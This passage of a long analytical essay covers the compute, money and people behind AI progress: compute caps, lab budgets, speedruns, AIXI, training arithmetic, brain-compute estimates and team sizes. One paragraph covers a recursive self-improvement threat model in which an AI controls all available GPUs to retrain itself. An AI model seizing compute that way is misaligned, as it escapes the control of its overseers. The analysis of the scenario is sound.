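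Small tests can rule out an algorithm that would be better at scale. Suppose a new design is five times less efficient than the transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP, perhaps because it has been tuned for a month and the transformer for nine years, but its relative efficiency grows as C^0.28, as the transformer's did against the LSTM. It would match the transformer at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and be 18 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A test at 10¹⁸ FLOP costs about $2 and would lead researchers to reject the design. A test at 3 × 10²⁰ costs about $700. Screening ten thousand ideas would cost about $22,000 at the smaller size and $7 million at the larger, where this design would only just match the transformer.

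Researchers can learn more by training several small models and comparing the slopes than by running a single small test. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing lead this way with modest equipment. But estimating a slope requires a tuned model at each size, and their own sensitivity figures show that long projections from a slope are uncertain. A laboratory would want to see larger runs before basing a product on the forecast. Gundlach and colleagues therefore warn that limits on compute would make it harder both to discover good algorithms and to benefit from them.

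Forethought argues that more compute speeds up discovery by letting researchers run more experiments and by making some good ideas easier to see. If nobody had thought of the transformer by 2026, even a poor implementation of it would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. On this view, the algorithm for general intelligence might be hard to recognise now but easy to recognise with a thousand times the compute.

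### Two studies with opposite advice on compute caps

Barnett expects much of algorithmic progress to continue under caps on compute, while Gundlach and colleagues expect such limits to slow it substantially. Their conclusions differ more than their views of the facts, because Barnett counts the ideas and Gundlach and colleagues weight each one by its importance.

By Barnett's count, a compute cap at GPT-2's level would allow the transformer but rule out the Chinchilla experiments. On the curves of Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer would still be about 200 times as efficient as the LSTM at that scale, compared with 352 times at the compute of 2023. The Chinchilla correction would improve efficiency only by a factor of about 2, so capped researchers would lose little by not discovering it. Including the constant factor of 2.6 that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to everything else,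 algorithms would have improved by a factor of about 500 instead of 3,360. This is rough arithmetic on uncertain curves, and it assumes that the cap blocked none of the smaller ideas. Still, it suggests that a cap would have reduced the efficiency gain by a factor of six or so, on top of the direct loss from smaller runs, but preserved most of the progress when measured in orders of magnitude.

The restrictions in the two studies also differ. Barnett's cap applies to the experiments behind one paper, while Gundlach and colleagues discuss the size of the runs in which people use the result. A rule that limits training runs but not research would stop few discoveries but make them less valuable. Forethought concludes that a hard limit on the size of training runs would work better than many people thought, because less of the past progress would have been available at constant compute. It also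 concludes that trying to restrict algorithms while letting training runs grow would work worse, because the larger runs would make new ideas easy to spot.

A proper test would combine the methods by measuring the gain from each of Barnett's 36 innovations at several scales and estimating the resources spent on validating it and rejecting the alternatives. Barnett proposes matching resources to gains, and interviewing researchers about how much unreported computing went into a published result.

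### What laboratories spend on experiments

The split between research and final training runs is the best clue to how much computing goes unreported. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs made up less than a tenth of OpenAI's total in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The pattern holds for companies of very different sizes, including MiniMax, which spent $141 million in a comparable year, and Z.ai, which spent $216 million.

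The $5 billion is partly an estimate. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research spending for 2024. The figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so those for the last quarter are projections. Nobody outside the company knows exactly how it separates training from research.

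The estimate for final runs is even less certain. Epoch AI had the best evidence about the cluster for GPT-4.5, and even there it assumed a range of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Those ranges put the cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure would leave about three quarters of the budget for other runs and other work.

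Not all of the remaining $4.5 billion went to testing algorithmic ideas, but if even a tenth did, the company spent $450 million in one year improving a learning algorithm whose basic form fits in 200 lines of code.

### Speedruns and automated experiments

Hobbyists and researchers compete in the NanoGPT speedrun to train a small language model as fast as possible. They start from random weights and must reach a fixed loss of 3.28 on a machine with eight H100 chips. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the early history. Karpathy's 2024 version, a copy of the smallest GPT-2, took the equivalent of 45 minutes. The record was 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. A post by Wang (2026) reports that an AI system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June 2026.

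That is a 35-fold improvement in about two years, and each attempt now costs about 35 cents in rented computing. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* compares the records with AI-generated estimates of their FLOP, and the savings in arithmetic closely track the savings in time. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from better algorithms and settings, and less of it from faster code.

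AI agents can now carry out this sort of search largely on their own. Karpathy (2026) released a project in which an agent edits the code for training a small language model on one graphics chip, trains for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improves, and repeats. Fortune (2026) reports that one of his agents ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together they made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster, an average of about half a percent each. At five minutes each, the 700 runs take 58 chip-hours, or about $120.

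Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much bigger effort. For two weeks, agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on a version of the speedrun in which contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and some other settings. Contestants try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours, the best agent needed 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. At $2 per chip-hour, this 2% improvement would have cost $28,000 in computing. These agents can clearly improve a learning algorithm, though the improvement they found in May 2026 was small and in an area that people had already searched hard.

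### Whether small gains survive at large scale

One result from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that improvements can be found with little compute. Most of the components they tested seemed to improve efficiency by the same factor at every scale. A small test measures the value of such a change correctly, so anyone with a few chips can find it. But together these changes gave only a small gain, which is hard to reconcile with the speedrun's factor of 35. That factor may include good ideas that their experiments left out, and they admit they could have missed a long tail of those. It may also come partly from tuning to one small model, one collection of text and one target loss.

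Some of the speedrun's gains have carried over to larger training runs. According to Karpathy's figures, quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI spent about $43,000 training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, and nanochat matched it for about $73 in January 2026, with many of the improvements taken from the speedrun. If computing per dollar grew 1.3 times a year, the rate Barnett uses, cheaper chips explain a factor of about six over those seven years, which leaves a factor of roughly 90 for software and data. The nanochat run uses tens of times as much computing as a speedrun, so these techniques still work at that larger scale, at least. The optimizer Muon became known through the speedrun, though the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had to add weight decay and adjust the size of its steps before it worked well at scale.

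Other results also change with scale, as they did in the search that found Lion. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han report that the 2022 recipe for the model GPT-NeoX beat GPT-2's recipe at the smaller budgets and lost to it at the largest, though they suspect noise in their tests. The Pile did worse than the 2019 text collection in their small runs, but they expect it to overtake that collection in larger ones because it contains much more text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helps at small scale and hurts when there is enough compute. Epoch AI thinks a handful of scale-dependent changes may have produced much of the efficiency that researchers used to credit to many separate inventions.

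Testing whether an improvement holds at full size is usually too expensive. To confirm that Karpathy's 20 changes still save 11% in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a laboratory would have to train one model with the changes and one without, at a total cost of about $44 million. The saving on the next run would be little more than $2 million. Developers therefore test such changes at intermediate sizes and rely on the trend, although this would not have been safe with the rule that Chinchilla corrected.

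## How much compute a short algorithm needs to run

Full-size tests are expensive because training a large model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, no matter how short the training code is. Theorists studied the gap between a program's length and its running time long before anyone trained a transformer.

### Short programs that take a long time

The physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, calls an object logically deep if it shows signs of having come from a long computation. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) formally defines the logical depth of a string x, at significance level b, as the time a computer needs to produce x from a program at most b bits longer than the shortest one. A million zeros are shallow because a tiny program prints them quickly. A million random digits are also shallow, because their shortest program contains them and only copies them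 out. The second million digits of π may be deep. They look random, but Bennett gives a short program for them, which computes π, discards the first million digits and prints the next million. He adds that nobody has proved them deep, since a shortcut might exist.

The weights of a large language model may also be logically deep. The code and the training data determine them, but the only known way to get them is to carry out the training. People who expect AGI to take little compute to train are guessing that some sufficiently capable set of weights is shallow, and nobody can prove them wrong.

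A longer program can also be faster. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, notes that some tasks have both a short, slow program and a long, quick one. A trained model is a long, quick program. A shorter, slower one would keep the training code and data, leave out the terabyte of weights, and train the model again for every question. The answers would be the same, but each would take months.

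### AIXI and AIXItl

Hutter's own theory of AI is the extreme case. His ideal agent, AIXI, acts in cycles numbered from 1 to m. In each cycle it takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice in cycle k on a single line:

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ_{q: U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^−ℓ(q)

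The last sum covers every program q that could be the agent's environment, meaning that q reproduces the observations and rewards when the general-purpose computer U runs it on the agent's actions. Each program has weight 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, as in Solomonoff's method of prediction. The rest of the line describes how the agent plans. It considers every possible future, assumes that it will choose well at each later step, averages over what the environment might do, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

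No computer can run AIXI exactly. A computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the best action, but there is no general way to determine when that has happened. The planning alone would also take an infeasible amount of compute. With two possible actions and two possible perceptions per cycle, looking a hundred cycles ahead involves 4¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁶⁰ sequences.

Hutter therefore defined AIXItl, which a computer can run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle, and keeps those it can prove never overestimate their future reward. In each cycle it runs all of these and takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that, by his measure of intelligence, AIXItl does at least as well as any agent within the same limits whose reward estimates have a short enough proof of validity. The length of its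 code grows only with the logarithms of the limits, but each cycle takes about t × 2ˡ steps, with the same factor 2ˡ as in Levin's search. If l is 80,000 bits, enough for the microgpt file, that factor is about 10²⁴⁰⁸².

If any program can solve the problem of AI, Hutter has written down a short one that can. He says that he has reduced the problem to "(mere) computational questions". He did this by separating efficient use of data from efficient use of computation. AIXI learns from as few observations as possible but may use any amount of computation on each. His example is the RSA cipher, whose public key is the product of two large prime numbers. The method for reading a message without the private key is short (find the two primes, then decrypt), so AIXI would need very little data to learn it. But finding the primes takes so long that people trust the cipher to protect their bank accounts.

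Small approximations of AIXI work. One, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the sum over all programs with a fast technique from data compression, and samples possible futures instead of listing them all. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter also grants that a practical system should have special-purpose methods built in from the start to reduce the compute it needs, which means writing a longer program.

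### The arithmetic of a training run

A transformer is incomparably cheaper than AIXItl, and its cost is easy to estimate. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOP to make a prediction. Calculating the derivatives takes about twice as much again, because, as the derivation in *CWM* (2025) shows, training needs derivatives with respect to the inputs of each layer as well as its weights. That makes 6N per token, and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) uses the resulting formula for D tokens:

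training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

The formula leaves out the comparisons that attention makes between positions. Based on the counts in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), these add a fraction of about S ÷ (12 × d), where S is the number of tokens the model sees at once and d is the length of the list of numbers for each token. With 8,192 tokens and lists of 16,000 numbers, they add about 4%.

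Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is the figure that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports. A graphics chip (GPU) that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need about 9.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or 3,000 years. Ten thousand of them would need 110 days, and at $2 per chip-hour the bill would be about $53 million. A desktop computer of 1996, doing perhaps 2 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, would need six billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed.

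That 1996 desktop could do the arithmetic for training microgpt in about a second, since training on 1,000 names of about seven tokens each takes about 1.8 × 10⁸ FLOP. The table applies the same formula to microgpt and three sizes of Llama 3, assuming that the two smaller Llama models also trained on about 15 trillion tokens. MATH is a set of competition math problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

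| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one chip at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 4,192 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | under a microsecond | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 7 × 10²³ | 57 years | 51.9% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 500 years | 68.0% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3,000 years | 73.8% | 51.1% |

The scores understate the effect of the extra compute, because Meta used the largest model to improve the smaller ones after their main training. Meta chose a standard transformer with minor changes, partly because it trains more stably than complicated designs. It credits the improvement over earlier Llama models mainly to better data and larger scale. Training the largest Llama 3 took almost 50 times as much compute as training the largest Llama 2.

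### Why the same code gives a toy or a leading model

Kaplan and colleagues measured how the error falls as a transformer grows. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss followed smooth curves throughout. When they divided the compute in the best way they knew, the relation was

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050,

where L and C are again the loss and the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and the tokenizer. Because the exponent is so small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%, and halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The later fit by Gundlach and colleagues, which sets aside the part of the loss that no model can remove, is kinder. Halving the remainder takes about 1,700 times the compute.

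The shape of the model mattered far less than its size. A network with six very wide layers reached a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. Someone with microgpt's code who wants a better model therefore has little to redesign. They need to enlarge a few settings, add a few lines of code to keep large runs stable, find more text and pay for more computation.

A scaling law predicts a transformer's loss, and it shows that each further cut of a fixed percentage in that loss takes several times as much compute as the last. It doesn't show what a model with a given loss can do, which developers find out by testing the model, or how much compute a transformer would need to reach general human ability.

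Companies have kept paying for large training runs. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Training Grok 4 on one chip at the rate used above would have taken some 40,000 years. The developers of the strongest closed models of 2026 have not published their training compute, and there are no firm outside estimates.

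The largest data centres give a rough idea of what is possible. Epoch AI puts the biggest at close to a gigawatt of power. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a gigawatt can run about 700,000 chips. Together they would do nearly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, enough to repeat the Llama 3 405B run in a day and a half or do 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a hundred days. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the true figures are probably higher.

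### One answer is cheap

Running a trained model takes much less compute than training it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the standard count of about two FLOP per weight per token. For Llama 3 405B that is 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a 500-word answer takes a little over a second of one chip's time and costs less than a tenth of a cent. Training the model took as much compute as generating 47 trillion tokens with it would.

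A project that can train a model can therefore run many copies of it. Ten thousand chips could generate nearly five million tokens a second, enough to run nearly half a million copies at ten tokens a second each.

This count leaves out memory, which often matters more. At one byte per weight, the 405B model fills 405 gigabytes, more than four chips with 100 gigabytes each can hold. The chips must also fetch every weight to write a token, and by the figures in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a high-end GPU can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² numbers. When the chips serve one person, each therefore contributes two or three tokens a second, not the 500 its arithmetic speed would allow. A data centre gets closer to 500 by fetching the weights once and using them for many customers' tokens. A copy serving one person at home can't share fetches this way, so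 home users run smaller models.

The smaller models have improved quickly. Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best from six to twelve months before. It warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best models of any size whose weights anyone can download have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

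Prices have fallen as well. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though unevenly across tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. After allowing for cheaper chips and competition between sellers, it attributes a factor of about three a year to more efficient algorithms. It also notes that benchmarks may give a distorted measure of how much practical ability a dollar buys.

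This is good evidence that general intelligence will eventually run on little hardware. But developers use data centres to train the models that run on home computers, often with help from a much larger model, as Meta did.

The compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance is also falling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how long this compute takes to halve, ranging from six to eight months. Reducing the Llama 3 405B run from 3,000 chip-years to one would take between 11 and 12 halvings, or about six to eight years. If the trend held, one person with one chip could match that model around 2030 to 2032 with a year's training, and sooner on a faster chip. But the reduction depends partly on better data, and that person would only be matching a model from 2024.

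### Long reasoning and many agents

While each token has become cheaper, developers have found uses for far more of them. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and an agent may work for hours, reading files and running programs. Inference compute is roughly

2 × N × tokens per attempt × number of attempts or agents.

If a thousand agents, each running a model with 405 billion weights, write a million tokens apiece, they use about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 23 days of one chip's time. This costs around $1,100, which a company can easily afford, but a person with one gaming card can't do the same computation in an afternoon.

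The rule of two FLOP per weight also fails for long texts, because the extra work of attention grows with the length of the text. With a million tokens in view and lists of 16,000 numbers, S ÷ (12 × d) is about 5, so each token would take about six times as much compute with ordinary attention. This is one reason developers look for kinds of attention that need less compute.

Some of this compute has moved into training, because in reinforcement learning a model has to generate the many attempts it learns from. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* also counts passes through a reward model, which scores each answer, and a critic, which outputs a value at every token. These additions make the learning algorithm somewhat longer, and the formula 6 × N × D no longer covers all the training compute.

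### The half that the early writers meant

Turing, McCarthy and Yudkowsky, in his remark about a 1996 desktop, made claims about running a finished mind, and none of them estimated how much computing it would take to train one. Language models have partly borne out those claims. Llama 3 8B needs 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. A good desktop of 2008 did perhaps 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and could have stored the weights in four gigabytes of memory, at half a byte per weight. Given the weights, it could have run a program that solves half of the competition problems in the table above, at three tokens a second. A desktop of 1996 would have taken 80 seconds per token and had far too little memory. Llama 3 8B falls well short of general human ability, so it doesn't settle whether a 2008 desktop could run an AGI.

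### Estimates of the brain's computing

Comparing with the brain doesn't depend on any existing algorithm. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four kinds of estimate. The first adds up the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. The second starts with a part that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. The third uses the brain's energy use and the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit to set an upper limit. The fourth, which he discussed only briefly, uses the amount of communication inside the brain.

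"How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?", a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith, gives most weight to estimates based on modelling the brain's mechanisms. Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible on this method. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. These figures estimate how much compute would be enough, not the minimum that could work, and he added that the right software "may be very hard to create". He also assumed enough memory and fast enough connections, which often limit performance more than FLOP/s does.

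A person learns over a lifetime, and 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds. Multiplying gives a rough counterpart to training compute.

| Estimate of the brain's FLOP/s | Chips needed to run it in real time | FLOP in 32 years | Time on one chip for the 32 years' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | one fortieth | 10²² | 10 months |
| 10¹⁵ | 2.5 | 10²⁴ | 79 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 250 | 10²⁶ | 7,900 years |

Training Llama 3 405B took about 38 times as much compute as the middle estimate for a human lifetime of learning, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. These figures leave out evolution, which is more like finding the algorithm than running it.

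On Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's compute, a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's would need a few chips to run, and a few dozen chips could do a lifetime's learning in two or three years. That learning would take a small fraction of the compute used in current training runs. To run on a 1996 desktop, though, an algorithm could use only one five-millionth of the compute in that estimate.

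People also learn from much less text than Llama 3 did. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 32 years would take in about 350 million words, and Llama 3 trained on more than 30,000 times as many tokens. On the middle estimate, the brain uses about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for each of those words, compared with 2.4 × 10¹² per token in Llama 3's training, although much of the brain's computation is for sight, movement and other functions. A better algorithm might therefore need far less data but not proportionately less computing, and AIXI is the extreme example of this trade-off.

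### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

Yudkowsky's view that evolution designed the brain badly implies that these figures are far too high. In a passage that *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* quotes, he calculates that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic limit, and he says its software must be less than 1% efficient. He also argues that because neurons are slow, a builder who can run a billion steps a second in sequence should need fewer operations in total than the brain does.

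*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* disputes each point. It estimates that the brain does about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts. A millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would leave about one electronvolt for each operation, which is less than reliable conventional computing needs. Chips have also become more parallel because a chip that carries out one instruction at a time wastes nearly all of its 100 billion transistors. The essay also argues that evolution arrived at similar neural circuits in several distant lineages and that researchers have since rediscovered them, so a software design better by many orders of magnitude is unlikely.

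The energy argument has little bearing on the number of operations a mind needs, because a machine could waste energy on each operation and still need very few of them. Yudkowsky's argument about long chains does concern that number. A serial machine never needs more operations than a parallel one, because it can carry out the same computation step by step. But he gives no figure for how many operations it would save. If a processor core does 5 × 10⁹ operations a second, a serial method must use about 80,000 times fewer operations to beat a GPU doing 4 × 10¹⁴. The software argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* is the one that bears on an undiscovered algorithm, and it is a judgement based on the record so far. Animals' brains all had to grow from cells and run on food, so it is hard to know how many of the possible designs evolution explored.

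The essay estimates that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP and uses this to limit how fast an AI could improve itself by retraining. When GPT-4 was among the largest models, fewer than a million high-end GPUs existed, and together they could do about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. If human level takes 10²⁶ FLOP and each further step takes ten times as much as the last, the first step would occupy all of those GPUs for more than a week. If human level takes only 10²⁴ FLOP, an AI controlling all of them could make about three steps in the same time. On the rough figures above, a single gigawatt data centre now does about a quarter as much computation per day as all those GPUs did.

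## How many people and how much money it takes

A gigawatt data centre costs far more than a small team can normally raise, but nobody needs one to think of a better algorithm. Eight people wrote the transformer paper, and a footnote lists what each of them did. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with attention and started the effort to test the idea. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first models. Noam Shazeer proposed dividing the attention scores by √d, using multiple attention heads and adding fixed position markers. The other four mostly tried variants and wrote software.

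Other people had already done much of the surrounding work. The team trained on standard public collections of translated sentences, including 4.5 million English–German pairs, so it didn't have to gather its own data. A program calculated the BLEU scores, so nobody had to judge the translations by hand.

The transformer is good evidence that a handful of people can invent a short and valuable algorithm, but a leading model uses many inventions. Barnett listed 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek had developed only five of them, and Barnett thinks even that share is probably an overestimate, because developers tend to cite their own work. So each part of a system may come from a small team, even if no single small team could have invented all the parts.

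### From four authors to three thousand

OpenAI's first GPT paper, from 2018, had four authors and the GPT-2 paper had six, according to the reference list in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), had 31. *When a Paper Has 1000 Authors* (Guo, Song and Zhang, 2025) counts how many authors the papers on later models had, including Meta's Llama series and Google's Gemini. Google says in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that over 3,000 of its people worked on Gemini.

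Some recent teams are much smaller. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 39 core contributors and 13 others, 11 of them at universities, for a model from the South Korean company Upstage. *GLM-5* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 core contributors and many others for a model from Z.ai.

| Model | Year | People listed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 |
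| GPT-1 | 2018 | 4 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 6 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 |
| Llama 1 | 2023 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | more than 200 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 68 |
| Gemini 1 | 2023 | 1,361 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 559 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 143 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | more than 3,000 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 48 core, and others |
| Solar Open 2 | 2026 | 52 |

The author list for Llama grew from 14 people to 559 in seventeen months, although the design hardly changed. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the number of authors rose about eightfold and the compute for the largest model almost fiftyfold. GPT-3 worked in much the same way as GPT-2 but had more than a hundred times as many weights and five times as many authors. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a workshop on GPT-3 where one participant compared such work to experiments at a large particle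 accelerator, which need many people with different skills. A 2015 physics paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had 5,154 authors, according to Language Log's *AI Hyperauthorship*.

Author lists are a rough measure of labour. Language Log counted 533 names for Llama 3, while Guo and colleagues give 559. They give 143 for DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek's own appendix lists about 200. Poleg shows in *Authors per AI Research Paper* that teams across AI research have grown over three decades, but warns that the number of authors doesn't measure how much each one contributed or how hard the discovery was.

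Meta's definitions allow a better estimate for Llama 3. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a core contributor is someone who worked on the project for at least two thirds of its duration, and a contributor worked on it for at least a fifth. With Language Log's 222 core contributors and 311 others, the least possible total is

222 × 2/3 + 311 × 1/5 ≈ 210 people for the whole project.

If every core contributor stayed throughout and the others just missed the two-thirds mark, the total is about 430. Both figures assume people worked on nothing else at the time. Either way, Llama 3 took hundreds of people, and the lists don't include the suppliers.

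### What all these people do

Of the 31 people on GPT-3, ten worked on the software and infrastructure for training it, including one who wrote fast routines for the graphics chips. Two collected and cleaned the text. Two others predicted from scaling laws that a giant model would keep improving, and helped decide how large to make it.

DeepSeek's appendix lists about 150 people in research and engineering, 31 in data annotation and 18 in business and compliance. It lists almost four times as many annotators as there were inventors of the transformer.

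Testing a model also takes people. To test GPT-4 on school and professional exams, OpenAI bought practice tests, checked them against the training data and paid contractors to grade the essays. Outside collaborators ran the bar exam. The team also found a bug that cut answers short in two mathematics competitions, and had to rerun them.

The work that a large training run requires does not depend on the length of the learning algorithm. Suppose that each chip, with its share of memory and cabling, breaks down on average once in five years. A person who trains microgpt on a laptop for a minute will almost never see a failure. A run on ten thousand chips can use essentially the same algorithm, but it will have a failure about every four hours, or some 600 in 110 days, and engineers have to write software that recovers from each one without losing much work.

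A small change to the code can also take a large experiment to get right. DeepSeek wanted to do much of its training with numbers stored in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which saves time and memory. With so few bits, each group of numbers has to share a scale. When the team used one scale for each block of 128 × 128 numbers in part of the derivative calculation, a model with 16 billion weights failed to train. Training worked when each group of 128 numbers had its own scale. DeepSeek suspects that a few tokens have much larger derivatives than the rest, which makes a shared scale too coarse for the other numbers in the block. The better grouping can now be copied in a few lines of code, but someone had to run the failed version to learn that it mattered.

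### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek-V3 became the best-known evidence that a leading model could be cheap. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Pretraining cost $5.328 million of this, teaching the model to handle longer texts cost $238,000, and post-training cost $10,000.

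The figure is believable for what it covers. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The formula for training compute therefore gives

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which each chip could finish in the reported time at about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A separate check in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours and concluded that DeepSeek had not evaded the known scaling laws. It gave a cost of only $2.9 million, because it assumed cheaper computing.

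DeepSeek says its $5.6 million figure covers the official training run and leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". The figure also excludes salaries, and it uses a rental price for the chips, which is not what a company pays to buy and house its own.

The same report describes some of the experiments that the figure omits. In the larger part of an experiment to check that 8-bit training was accurate enough, DeepSeek trained a model with about 230 billion weights on 0.9 trillion tokens, once in 8-bit form and once in 16-bit form. If that model used 21 billion weights per token, as the similarly sized DeepSeek-V2 did, the two runs took about 7% as much arithmetic as the final model, or roughly $370,000 worth. The $10,000 for post-training also excludes the cost of the separate R1-series reasoning models, whose methods DeepSeek transferred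 to V3.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much it spent on computing in total. If its final run took a similar share of that spending as final runs did at the three developers that Denain and Wu studied, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million. SemiAnalysis (2025), a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that the company had spent well over $500 million on chips in its history. That estimate includes hardware for many other purposes and relies on sources that outsiders can't check. But it measures what it cost to become a company able to train DeepSeek-V3, which is the relevant cost for anyone who hopes to start from nothing.

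Other developers' runs look just as cheap on the same basis. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at $2 an hour. But OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, so gpt-oss probably doesn't show what a company could do with only $4.2 million.

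The Allen Institute for AI, in *Olmo 3* (2025), objects to single dollar figures for this reason. Its model with 32 billion weights would cost $2.75 million at the same price, but only because the institute was applying a recipe it had already worked out. The institute adds that post-training and repeated testing use a significant share of the computing. In one post-training stage it tried four step sizes, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, which took about 37,000 chip-hours, or $74,000.

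### What a small team borrows

A team that starts from someone else's weights can avoid most of the cost of training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* gives figures for two models with 70 billion weights. The Swiss developers of Apertus trained theirs from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 million chip-hours, or $12 million. The developers of SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, continued training a Llama model on 200 billion tokens, which took about 76,000 chip-hours, or $152,000. They also adapted a smaller model, with 9 billion weights, in 1,350 chip-hours (a week on eight chips) for about $2,700.

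Two or three people could do such a project well, but they may start from weights that hundreds of Meta contributors helped produce. They would also depend on Nvidia's chips, free libraries such as PyTorch and a huge amount of other people's writing. A small team can build a strong model if these suppliers exist and let it use their work. The basement team in Yudkowsky's scenario would need less from suppliers, because its lead would come from insights that nobody else had.

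### Small laboratories with a new idea

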